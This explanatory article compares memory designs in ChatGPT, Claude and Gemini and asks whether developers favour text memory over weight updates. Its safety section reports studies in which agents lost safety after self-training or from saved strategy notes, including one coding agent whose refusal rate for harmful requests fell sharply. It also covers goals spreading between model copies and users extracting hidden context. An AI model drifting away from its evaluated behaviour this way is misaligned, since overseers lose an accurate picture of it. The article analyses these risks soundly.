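# What the memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show about how AI assistants will learn

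## Where an AI assistant can keep what it learns

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are AI assistants that each run on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece is likely to come next. Since 2024, all three have gained memory features, which carry information from one conversation into later ones. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant can suggest recipes without meat when she asks for dinner ideas in June.

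The assistant appears to have learned something about her. An AI system can store such a fact in several places, and a fact that is easy to remove from one may be very hard to remove from another.

### Weights, context and external memory

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how training sets them. The developer gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, and after millions of sentences the model produces likely words such as "right" or "around". General knowledge enters the weights in the same way. The model learns that vegetarians do not eat chicken because training text mentions it so often, but its weights do not contain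 the fact that a particular user is vegetarian.

A model can learn from its context, which is the text the product gives it for each answer. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product inserts. When a user types "I'm vegetarian, what can I cook tonight?", the model can immediately suggest vegetarian meals without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

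A context lasts only as long as software keeps supplying it. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to Claude is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation again with each request. A programmer can write some of Claude's earlier replies in that conversation by hand. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but only for five minutes after the last one.

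This is why a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. When the user opens a new chat the next morning, the weights are the same and the new context does not contain her sentence. Telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights either, as Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) points out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies do release updated versions, but conversations don't change the weights between releases.

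External memory gets around this by storing information outside the weights, usually as text, and adding it to the context when needed. The product saves a line such as "User is vegetarian" in a database and includes it in later conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences among the details a user might ask ChatGPT to remember. The product can also use retrieval, searching stored material for anything relevant to the current request, so that a question about dinner brings up an earlier chat about food. Or it can keep a running profile, a summary of the user that a model writes and updates, and add it to each new conversation. The three assistants combine these methods in different ways, but in every case the model receives text about the user and its weights don't change.

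### Writing the fact into the weights

A developer could instead train the model further on sentences about this user's diet, until it suggested meatless meals even with nothing about her in the context. The main technical obstacle, known since 1989, is catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines as the substantial degradation of earlier capabilities caused by later learning. The same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them to store something new can damage what the model had already learned.

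O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a model retains earlier facts as new ones are trained into its weights. They used twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For each fact they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model, and merged it into the main weights before starting the next. After the twentieth, they asked the model about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training for each fact was one statement repeated in two formats, and 46% when it was 24 varied examples. The original model answered 91% correctly when the fact was in its prompt, although the researchers graded that test more leniently.

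These numbers come from a model far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages, which should not be read as estimates for a commercial product. How well an early fact survived depended mainly on how the researchers trained the later ones. Using varied examples in the later training raised retention by about 38 percentage points, while the way the early fact itself was trained had no clear effect. A model can also lose the use of a fact while its weights still carry some of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the repeated-statement model could no longer answer a single question. Learning such a fact had raised the probability the model gave to the original statement, and typically about 69% of that increase remained after all the later training.

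### Two routes, and a way between them

Continual learning means gaining knowledge or skill after release and keeping it, by whatever mechanism. *Continual Learning Exam* puts this in a compact form. Let θ stand for the weights and s for everything the system retains outside them. An experience e then turns the pair (θ, s) into a new pair:

(θ, s) + e → (θ′, s′)

A system that takes the external-memory (or retrieval-based) route stores text and later supplies it as context, which changes s but leaves the model's weights, θ, unchanged. The weight-update route changes θ, and a system can use both routes.

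The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term more narrowly, reserving it for changes to the weights, and treats ChatGPT's recall of a user's name as mere lookup. That usage is reasonable, but it settles by definition whether a memory feature can be a way of learning, so it is of little help in working out what developers have chosen. The broad usage, however, risks counting every database as a learner. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that what a system gains from experience survive delay and interference, stay open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to situations unlike the remembered one. For the vegetarian user, that would mean the assistant still leaves out meat months later, adjusts when she starts eating fish, and takes gelatine into account when she asks about sweets.

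Information can also move from one place to the other. Consolidation is the transfer of information from the context or an external store into the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, a study from Zhejiang University and ByteDance, give it a precise meaning. They start from a model that does better on some set of questions when it has a certain context. Consolidation should produce an updated model that does as well without that context, and no worse on everything else. Their measure of the first requirement is the consolidation rate:

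consolidation rate = (score after the update − original score) ÷ (score with the context − original score)

Suppose 40% of an assistant's dinner suggestions suit the vegetarian user when it has no note about her, and 100% do when it has one. If an update to the weights raises the figure without the note to 85%, it has closed 45 points of the 60-point gap, so the consolidation rate is 75%. A separate retention rate compares performance before and after the update on questions that the new information should not affect.

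In *Cortex*, a model reads the context and writes questions that the context might help answer later. The model answers those questions with the context in view, and a copy of it then trains to give the same answers without the context. Only newly added weights change, which limits the damage to the model's existing abilities. In one test, the researchers made fifty factual edits, in sequence, to a model with 14 billion weights. One version of the method recovered 88.9% of the benefit of the context and kept 99.8% of the model's performance elsewhere. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the 46% of O'Neill and colleagues, but this result suggests that catastrophic forgetting is not an unavoidable effect of changing weights. Google is working on the same problem. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a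 method from Google Research, published in October 2026, that moves recent information into the weights during an offline "sleep" phase.

Some researchers want consolidation to be a normal part of how an assistant works. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a system that stores new experiences outside the model for immediate use and, at long intervals, distils what is generally useful into the weights. The external store is a permanent part of the system and also supplies material for later training. Someone who saw only the store could not tell whether the system also updated the weights.

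### One user's weights and everyone's weights

"Changing the weights" can mean two different practices. One is a per-user weight update, which changes weights that serve only one user or organisation. The vegetarian user might have a small adapter of her own, which the company would load whenever she logged in. This already exists in a limited form for organisations. Transformer notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for Gemini models. But these customers deliberately train a model for some purpose, and the model doesn't update itself as people chat with it.

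Pooled training uses many users' conversations to train the next version of the weights that everyone shares. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train on both the chats and what ChatGPT remembers from personal accounts when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

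If the user leaves that setting on and her chat from March becomes training material, that chat and many like it might make the next model better at planning vegetarian meals for anybody. The model still would not treat her as a vegetarian, because all users get the same weights and a blank conversation contains nothing that identifies her. The product still needs to put a note about her diet in the context.

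A company can choose not to change any weights for individual users and still train its shared weights on their conversations a few months later. Evidence that a memory feature works without changing weights for each user is therefore not evidence that the company doesn't train on their conversations.

### Why the route matters for safety

People can inspect and remove what an assistant stores as text. ChatGPT users can review, correct and delete what the product remembers, though deletion can take several steps. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the summary it shows users may leave things out. People can't inspect or edit a model's weights this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found support this, since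 a model may still hold part of a fact after it stops answering questions about it.

Changing an assistant's weights can also make its safety evaluation out of date. Evaluators test one set of weights, and their findings apply to the released product for as long as it runs on those weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Many users who object to its refusals turn out to have honest reasons, and over thousands of conversations it comes to refuse less. The original test no longer describes the assistant, even though no one attacked it. The problem is milder with pooled training, which produces distinct versions that a developer can test before release. Continuous updates for each user would give evaluators a different model to test for every customer.

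The coding assistant is hypothetical, but there is experimental evidence for the drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had created, and found that safety scores fell in every model that had generated its own training data. One computer-using agent avoided phishing websites before this training but clicked on them afterwards.

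The same study shows that an agent can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent write down strategies from its past work, then supplied those notes as context. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. An evaluation of the model without the notes would have missed this drop. The remedy is simple, because removing the notes restores the model that the evaluators tested.

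Keeping memories as text is less simple when many copies of a model read from and write to one store. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI systems that learn in use, argues that goals and values could then spread between copies, as one saves a conclusion about what it should aim for and the others pick it up. Several coding agents working from one shared instruction file are an early, harmless version of this. The essay adds that text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent can copy a file far more easily than it can copy a model's weights, but it still favours readable text over opaque changes to weights. Its forecast is about future systems and has little bearing on a note about one user's diet that only her own conversations draw on.

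### What an outsider can infer

Evaluators, regulators and users therefore have reason to care which route the developers take, but they can observe only the products. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store text and show it to the model, and do not change the weights for each user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have settled on external memory as the way their systems will go on learning after release. They might also have chosen text for personal details alone, or be using it until a method of consolidation is ready. A company would store the vegetarian user's note the same way in all three cases, so outsiders cannot tell from the memory feature alone which route it has chosen.

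## How memory works in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish announcements and help pages about their memory features. These are a good guide to what a user can switch on, edit or delete, but they give few details of the text the model receives. Most of those details come from users who have got the assistants to print normally hidden parts of their context. This method can recover stored text almost word for word, but a language model asked to recite its instructions sometimes makes some of them up.

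To compare the designs, suppose the vegetarian user mentions to her assistant in May that she is going to Singapore for work in July. A good memory system has to save the plan, retrieve it in June when she wants help with hotels and restaurants, and treat the trip as past by September.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small share of its free and paying users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), people could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. For example, if a parent had mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a birthday card showing a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, dates the feature's launch to April 2024. By September 2024 it had reached Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users.

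The model writes these memories with a tool called "bio", a function that it calls by addressing a message to the tool instead of the user. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published the tool's description in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the day after OpenAI's announcement. He found it in the instructions that ChatGPT receives at the start of every conversation. The model can send bio anything worth keeping, and the text then appears in later conversations under the heading "model set context".

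If the user says "remember I'm travelling to Singapore in July", the model sends a line about the trip to the bio tool. The product saves the line and adds it, along with the other saved lines, to each new conversation. In June, when the user asks about hotels, the model has the destination in its context. In September, the line still describes the trip as upcoming, unless the user has deleted it. Khemani (2026) describes a real case in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk drawing on a year of reverse engineering these products. An entry about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru was still entering his context long after it had stopped being true.

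*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested them from OpenAI under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and donated them for research. The exported files include the messages between the model and the bio tool, so the researchers could match each memory to the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one user message in eleven led to one.

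Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers searched for a list of trigger words, so they would have missed requests phrased differently, but such requests are unlikely to account for much of the other 96%. OpenAI later described saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember, but this understates how readily the model saved information.

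Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories, and psychological information, such as a fear of failure, in 52%. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories. In a check of 100 entries, two human annotators agreed with each other on the personal-data categories 88% of the time, and with the model 74% of the time. It is much more certain that the memories exist, because the exports are OpenAI's own records rather than text recited by a model. The exports also show that a saved memory is a short piece of text.

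### From saved notes to a running profile

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from the saved list to all of a user's past conversations, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version in June, with short-term continuity between chats. The announcement mentioned "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from past chats, but did not explain how it gathers them. OpenAI has since named the method "dreaming". A background process goes through many of a user's conversations and writes memories from them, so the user doesn't have to ask and the model doesn't have to take notes while answering.

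On its help page about saved memories, OpenAI explains in general terms how remembered information reaches the model. Relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", as happens with custom instructions, the standing guidance that a user writes for ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that the page applies to chat history too.

Within weeks, outsiders had found out what this added text looked like. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes what he extracted from two of his own accounts. The saved memories were there, in a dated list. Below them, on his main account, came five more sections:

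- 15 notes on how he liked ChatGPT to respond, such as a preference for structured formatting;
- 8 highlights from past conversations, some of them going back to 2023;
- 14 facts about him, including his first name, his city and his work in AI security;
- about 40 of his latest chats, each with a time, a title of a few words and everything he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies;
- 17 items of technical data, such as the age of the account and the size of his screen.

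Rehberger had also expected to find a search tool. To test for one, he asked three times about distinctive one-off chats from about a year earlier, but ChatGPT's answers showed no sign that the chats had taken place. So in May 2025, ChatGPT seems to have had access to older conversations only through what the background process had extracted from them.

Rehberger warned that parts of his printouts might be wrong, and he found that the model had made up three "memory-wipe events", apparently because recent chats had been about memory. The overall structure is more certain because it appeared in both accounts. One account had no facts about him yet, which would make sense if the profile builds up with use, since he had hardly used that account until a few weeks earlier.

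Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, extracted similar sections from his own account. The matching headings prove little because his prompt listed them, but the contents are better evidence. They included his home in Half Moon Bay, California, his fondness for pelicans and his work on SQLite databases. The Half Moon Bay detail was consistent with an earlier image ChatGPT had made for him. He had given it a photograph of a dog and asked it to add a pelican costume, and it also added a Half Moon Bay sign that he had not requested. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could guess where a photograph was taken, because ChatGPT already had information about where he lived.

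Khemani calls this kind of text a running profile. His had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,000 English words. He estimates that ChatGPT updated it every few days. These figures come from one user's investigation, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. He also noticed that the entries were full of keywords, which a capable model can connect to whatever the user is discussing.

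With this design, the user no longer has to say "remember" for the assistant to retain her trip to Singapore. She might only ask in May which district suits a business traveller. In her next conversation, that question is in the list of recent chats, and some days later the background process may add to her profile that she has a work trip in July. But the process now has to infer a plan from a question, and it can get this wrong. Khemani's profile recorded visits to both Thailand and Turkey, when he had only been choosing between them.

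ChatGPT applied the profile to every new conversation, which irritated people who used it for unrelated things. In August 2025 OpenAI added project-only memory. As Willison reported in *ChatGPT release notes* (2025), chats in a project with this setting can draw on one another, but nothing passes between them and the user's other conversations. If the user plans her trip inside such a project, ChatGPT will not mention Singapore in an ordinary chat about dinner.

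### Search and the June 2026 rebuild

In January 2026, ChatGPT gained a search tool like the one Rehberger had looked for. In a release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, OpenAI promised Plus and Pro subscribers that ChatGPT would more reliably find specific details from past chats when they asked, and would show the chats it used as sources. The tool's internal name is PersonalContextAgentTool, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users*. The name came from Tibor Blaho, an outsider, who also reported that the search reaches back to the creation of the account. Khemani found that the model writes a query and receives summarised context.

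ChatGPT can also search past chats for details missing from the profile. If the user asks in June which hotel she liked in an earlier chat, the profile may contain only the destination and the month, but a search can find the hotel's name. ChatGPT does not search past chats for every response. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.

In early June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around dreaming. The company acknowledged that the first version of dreaming had never been good enough to work alone, so OpenAI had used it alongside the saved list. In its comparison of the three generations of memory, OpenAI labels the 2025 system as saved memories plus dreaming and the 2026 system as dreaming only. The rebuilt system went first to Plus and Pro users in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries and the Free and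 Go plans within weeks.

Dreaming now also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. If the user asks for a takeaway in September, ChatGPT should look near her home. The saved list of 2024 had no such step, so she had to notice outdated lines herself.

The rebuild also added a memory summary, a page where users can read what ChatGPT knows about them, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary as continuous prose, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users could already see the saved list in their settings, but they could not see the profile and still cannot. Khemani explains that a model writes the summary from the profile, which a model has already written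 from the conversations.

Some of the controls change ChatGPT's behaviour without deleting the stored information. If the user's employer cancels the trip and she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT will refer to Singapore less often, but the chat from May stays in her history. Khemani says that the June update deprecated the saved list, but OpenAI still lets some users switch back to it as a "legacy" experience.

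Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. It is less clear whether the background process reads this material when it updates the profile. Khemani had flight and hotel bookings for Thailand in his connected email, but his profile still listed Turkey.

### Claude's search, daily summary and topics

Anthropic started by letting Claude search a user's past chats. Users on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans have been able to ask for this since 11 August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to list its tools, and the list included two for this search. The conversation_search tool finds past conversations by topic, and recent_chats fetches them by date, which helps with a question like "what did we discuss last week?"

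In this first version, Claude wrote no notes about the user. The store was her chat history, and every conversation began with none of it in the context. When she asks in June what they said about Singapore, Claude calls the search tool, which adds text from the earlier chat to the context. If she only asks for a packing list for July, nothing about Singapore enters the context unless Claude searches without being asked. The tool call is visible in the chat, so she can tell when Claude has looked something up, whereas ChatGPT's profile influenced conversations without any such sign. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the search as retrieval-augmented generation.

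Khemani published a blog post on 11 September 2025 arguing that Claude's memory was the opposite of ChatGPT's. That same day, Anthropic released a running profile for Claude, first to Team plans, then to Enterprise on 18 September and Max on 23 October. Pro users got it over the next two weeks, and free users got it on 2 March 2026.

Anthropic calls this profile a memory summary. Every 24 hours, the system summarized the user's chats and added the summary to every new conversation outside a project. Each project had its own memory and summary. Khemani measured the main summary at about 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the length of his ChatGPT profile. It used complete sentences, while the ChatGPT profile was packed with keywords. Users could read and edit the whole summary in their settings, and edits took effect in the next conversation, even before the daily update.

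Claude's summary focused on work, so it was more likely to include a business trip than a holiday. If the user mentioned a trip to Singapore on a Monday morning, the summary might not have included it that afternoon, but should have by Tuesday. In the meantime, Claude could search for the morning's chat if her plan included search.

On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries, sorted into categories, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. Khemani's measurements of Claude therefore apply to a design that most users no longer have, although it remains available on Enterprise plans. On 25 August, Anthropic added a list of these entries to the settings, under Topics, where users can edit or delete them. The same update extended memory to cloud sessions of Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks.

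Claude now saves an entry about the Singapore trip while the user is talking about it, even if she doesn't ask, and a chat she opens a few minutes later can use that entry. If her employer moves the trip to August, Claude can correct the entry as soon as she mentions the change. Anthropic gives the similar example of a changed deadline. Anthropic does not say in its documentation whether Claude receives every entry at the start of a conversation or reads only those that seem relevant. It also does not describe a step like ChatGPT's rewriting of past trips, so an entry about July could stay in the future tense until a later conversation gives Claude a reason to change it.

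By default, Claude saves nothing in these entries about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If the user were travelling to Singapore for an operation, Claude should leave out the operation unless she had turned on a separate setting. It will not save some details, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. Deleting a chat used to remove its contents from the daily summary too. Now a topic remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, and she has to delete it separately.

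### Gemini's saved info, past chats and connected apps

Gemini's simplest form of memory resembles ChatGPT's saved memories. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that a user can type in something for Gemini to remember, or tell it during a chat, and can edit or delete the entry later. One of Google's examples, "Always give me vegetarian recipes", would suit the user in this story. As with ChatGPT, the user would have to tell Gemini to remember the Singapore trip and delete the entry afterward. Gemini usually shows a label under responses that use a saved entry, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. The help page gives no launch date for the feature.

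Google added a more automatic form of memory to Gemini on 13 August 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). Before then, Gemini could refer to past chats only when a subscriber asked it to. Under the new "personal context" setting, it learns "key details and preferences" from past conversations and uses them without being asked. The setting was on by default and worked at first with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in selected countries, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. The feature reached Britain in April 2026, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* calls the setting "Memory".

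Google says less than OpenAI or Anthropic about how its assistant's memory works. Its announcement gives examples of the results, such as an idea for a birthday party based on a comic-book character the user has discussed, but Google has not publicly explained how Gemini produces them. It is unclear from the announcement whether Gemini takes notes during a chat or a separate process writes them later, how often the notes change, or whether all of them go into each new conversation.

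In an outside investigation, Khemani reports that Gemini also keeps a running profile, with the times each memory was created and last updated. A model with access to these times could work out in September that a plan made in May for July is out of date, though timestamps alone don't ensure that it will. Khemani does not say how large the profile is or how often it is refreshed.

Google has been more open about Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use information from a person's other Google products. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the company released a test version first to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States in January 2026. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper Google released alongside it, describes how the model identifies what personal information would help answer a question, then calls tools that search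 the user's connected apps. These searches use dense retrieval, which represents each item as a list of numbers and looks for items whose numbers are close to those of the query. They can therefore find a hotel confirmation even when the email and the question have no words in common.

The results then have to fit into the model's context. The Gemini 3 models that Venkatachary describes can take in a million tokens at once, but a person's emails and photos can exceed that many times over. Google therefore uses a method it calls context packing, which selects and condenses the relevant pieces and places them in the model's "working memory", meaning its context.

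Venkatachary gives the example of a user asking for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails, checks earlier restaurant bookings for the user's tastes, and can also consult past chats, searches and YouTube history. If the user who is going to Singapore has connected Gmail, Gemini can find the trip in her inbox when she asks, even if she has never mentioned it. Google leaves these connections off by default.

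According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the system determines for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Even this fuller account is mostly about emails and photos. Venkatachary mentions past chats as one source among several, without saying how Gemini writes or stores memories from them. Google now offers the test version to eligible users in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

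### The designs compared

The table lists the main changes by product. Its last column separates what the companies document from what outsiders have inferred.

| Date | Feature | What the product stores, and when | How it reaches the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 (test) | ChatGPT saved memories | Short notes, during the chat | Whole list in each new conversation | Company describes the notes; outsiders found the tool and the placement |
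| Apr 2025 | ChatGPT chat history ("dreaming") | Profile from many chats, in the background; about 4,000 tokens, revised every few days | Profile and recent user messages in each new conversation | Company describes the background process; outsiders found the layout, size and interval |
| Jan 2026 | ChatGPT search of past chats | Nothing new | Summaries of relevant chats, on demand | Company describes the search; outsiders found the tool |
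| June 2026 | ChatGPT rebuilt dreaming | Profile that changes as time passes, in the background | Relevant context in new conversations, plus search | Company describes the updating; outsiders found that the visible summary is not the profile |
| Aug 2025 | Claude search | Nothing new | Text from past chats, through visible tool calls | Company; outsiders found the tool names |
| Sept 2025 | Claude memory summary | Summary of chats, every 24 hours; about 1,000 tokens | Summary in each new conversation outside projects | Company; outsiders measured the size |
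| July 2026 (editable list in Aug) | Claude topics | Separate entries, during the chat | Claude reads entries during conversations | Company; selection of entries undisclosed |
| Undated | Gemini saved info | Entries from the user, at the user's request | Undisclosed; a label usually shows their use | Company |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini personal context | Details and preferences from past chats; timing undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company gives only the effect; outsiders report a profile with time stamps |
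| Jan 2026 | Gemini Personal Intelligence | No separate note needed; information stays in the user's apps | Search results, condensed to fit the context | Company |

ChatGPT and Claude have moved in opposite directions. In 2024, ChatGPT took notes during chats, but by June 2026 it relied on a background process that runs afterwards. Claude began with search, added a summary updated daily, and in July 2026 replaced the summary with notes that it takes during chats. For a few weeks that summer, while some Claude users were still waiting for the change, the two products had nearly the same design. Khemani told an audience of engineers that they had converged on a running profile plus search. This was accurate for the versions he had studied, but Claude's switch to notes soon made it outdated.

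The approaches differ in when the model writes a memory, and each suits some facts better than others. A note taken during the chat is available at once, which helps when plans change, such as when the user's trip moves to August. A background process can compare many conversations to find facts that nobody stated outright, and it can revisit a memory of an event after the date has passed.

None of the documented changes involves training weights for an individual user. Memory also carries over from one model to another, which suggests that it is stored as text. A developer trains an adapter for a particular model, so a company that kept memories in adapters would need to retrain them for every model it offered. Embrace The Red's investigation found that ChatGPT's memory seemed to work the same way with o3 and GPT-4o. Google lets people use Personal Intelligence with any model in the Gemini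 menu. Anthropic kept the same daily summary while releasing many new Claude models between September 2025 and July 2026. When it moved users to a new memory system, those who thought Claude had forgotten something could export the old memory and paste the missing part into a chat.

People can move memories from one company's assistant to another's. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji) introduces a Google tool that brings memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, and Claude has an experimental feature for importing and exporting memories. The models behind these products do not share weights, but they can all read a note that the user is going to Singapore in July. This shows only that the portable part of a memory is text, and a company might keep something else that it does not export.

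The outsiders' methods have a similar limit. Asking a model to print its context can reveal a hidden profile, but not a change to its weights. However, stored text is enough to explain everything that Willison, Rehberger and Khemani saw, from the Half Moon Bay sign to the trip to Turkey that never took place. Khemani still describes the running profile as a form of continual learning, because it shapes each conversation and is then revised with new information from that conversation. He places this loop outside the weights and considers it an open question whether it will ever move into them.

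## The view that developers have committed to external memory

The boldest interpretation of the memory features is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already decided to train a model, fix its weights, and let anything it learns after release accumulate as text. ChatGPT's profile and Claude's topics would then be early versions of a permanent arrangement.

This reading is right only if the companies expect stored text to be enough and plan their models and products around that expectation. Their current use of external memory doesn't show this, because a company that stores text only for lack of a better method would also use it now, then switch when a better method appeared.

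### Three rivals and the same choice

The products are the first evidence for this view. OpenAI started with short notes, Anthropic with search, and Google with entries that users mostly wrote themselves. None of the three is known to have moved a user's information into a model's weights, although each had chances to. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, January 2026 and June 2026, and Anthropic went from search to a daily summary to separate entries in eleven months. Each time, the company replaced or extended one text system with another.

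OpenAI's June 2026 rebuild is the most telling of these changes. OpenAI was planning for the long term, and it knew that its existing system fell short on the problems of staleness, correctness and scale that arise when memory has to serve hundreds of millions of people over several years. It responded by investing in a more capable and cheaper way of writing memories as text.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers also now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

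The agreement among the three companies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately. They can study one another's products, and they face similar costs and user demands. They also share a commercial reason to build some kind of memory. Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, calls memory OpenAI's "real moat", because people who have given ChatGPT their history and trust will find it hard to leave. This motive explains why all three companies offer memory, but not why they store it as text. If anything, it is a reason to avoid text, since Google's import tool shows how easily users can take their notes to a competitor.

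A more serious problem is that a company's choice shows only which of its available options it preferred. If no method of updating weights worked well enough for hundreds of millions of users in 2025, even a company eager for one would have built what OpenAI built. The product history makes it unlikely that any of the three companies had a reliable method ready and preferred it, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if they had one.

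### Altman's trillion tokens

Statements by the companies' leaders might fill that gap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the plainest one in May 2025, at an event for founders held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. An audience member asked about customisation, and whether training models further for particular applications was just a stopgap until the core models improved.

In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman described his "platonic ideal" as a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, holding every conversation, book and email from a person's life. New experience would be added to the end of the context, while "the model never retrains, the weights never customize". A company could do the same with its own data, and he regarded anything else as a compromise.

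This is a much more ambitious form of external memory than ChatGPT's. A trillion tokens is 250 million times the length of the profile Khemani extracted from his account. With that much room, the product would not need summaries, which can lose details. ChatGPT's profile, for example, recorded that Khemani had taken a trip to Turkey when he had only considered it. A model with the original chats in its context could have avoided this mistake, because they showed that he was still choosing. If Altman's ideal guides OpenAI, profiles and search approximate one enormous context until the company can afford it.

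His answer is narrower than the quotation suggests, however, because he had been asked about customisation, which is how a model comes to fit one person or company. He ended by saying he hoped OpenAI would eventually do customisation this way. A company could leave the weights unchanged for each user and still train new skills into everyone's model. Altman probably meant that the model "never retrains" for the individual, since taken literally the phrase would also stop OpenAI from improving the model.

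He also said that OpenAI could not reach the ideal yet. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the company had no master plan beyond making great models and good products, and that it was probably not yet thinking about what it would build the following year. He also expressed doubt about people who choose a distant goal and work backwards from it. It would therefore be odd to treat his own distant goal as a decision that binds OpenAI's researchers.

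In December 2025, The Independent reported Altman's prediction that the next big breakthrough would come when AI systems gain "infinite, perfect memory", and that OpenAI was working towards this in 2026. Word-for-word recall is much easier to get from stored text than from weights, so the goal suits external memory. But according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a second-hand summary of his views, models still lack continuous learning. If the summary is accurate, Altman did not think ChatGPT's memory had solved that problem.

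### The bet on long contexts

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes the laboratories' approach as a bet. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he explains that the laboratories are training models on millions of tasks whose results a computer can check. They hope this will produce general problem-solving skills, including the ability to keep working for weeks despite errors and setbacks.

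If this approach works, it will matter little that models need vastly more examples than people do during training, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. How quickly the model learns within a session will matter more, and this has been improving. Patel gives the example of a new employee, who may need six months to become useful. A model that could hold those six months of experience in its context could learn the job without any change to its weights.

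*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much text this would take. In its estimate, a worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, assuming six hours of thought at the speed of speech. Rounded up, that is 100,000 tokens a day, or about 18 million in six months. Screenshots use far more tokens. At two images a second, a million tokens would cover only half an hour of computer work, and eight months would take 10 billion.

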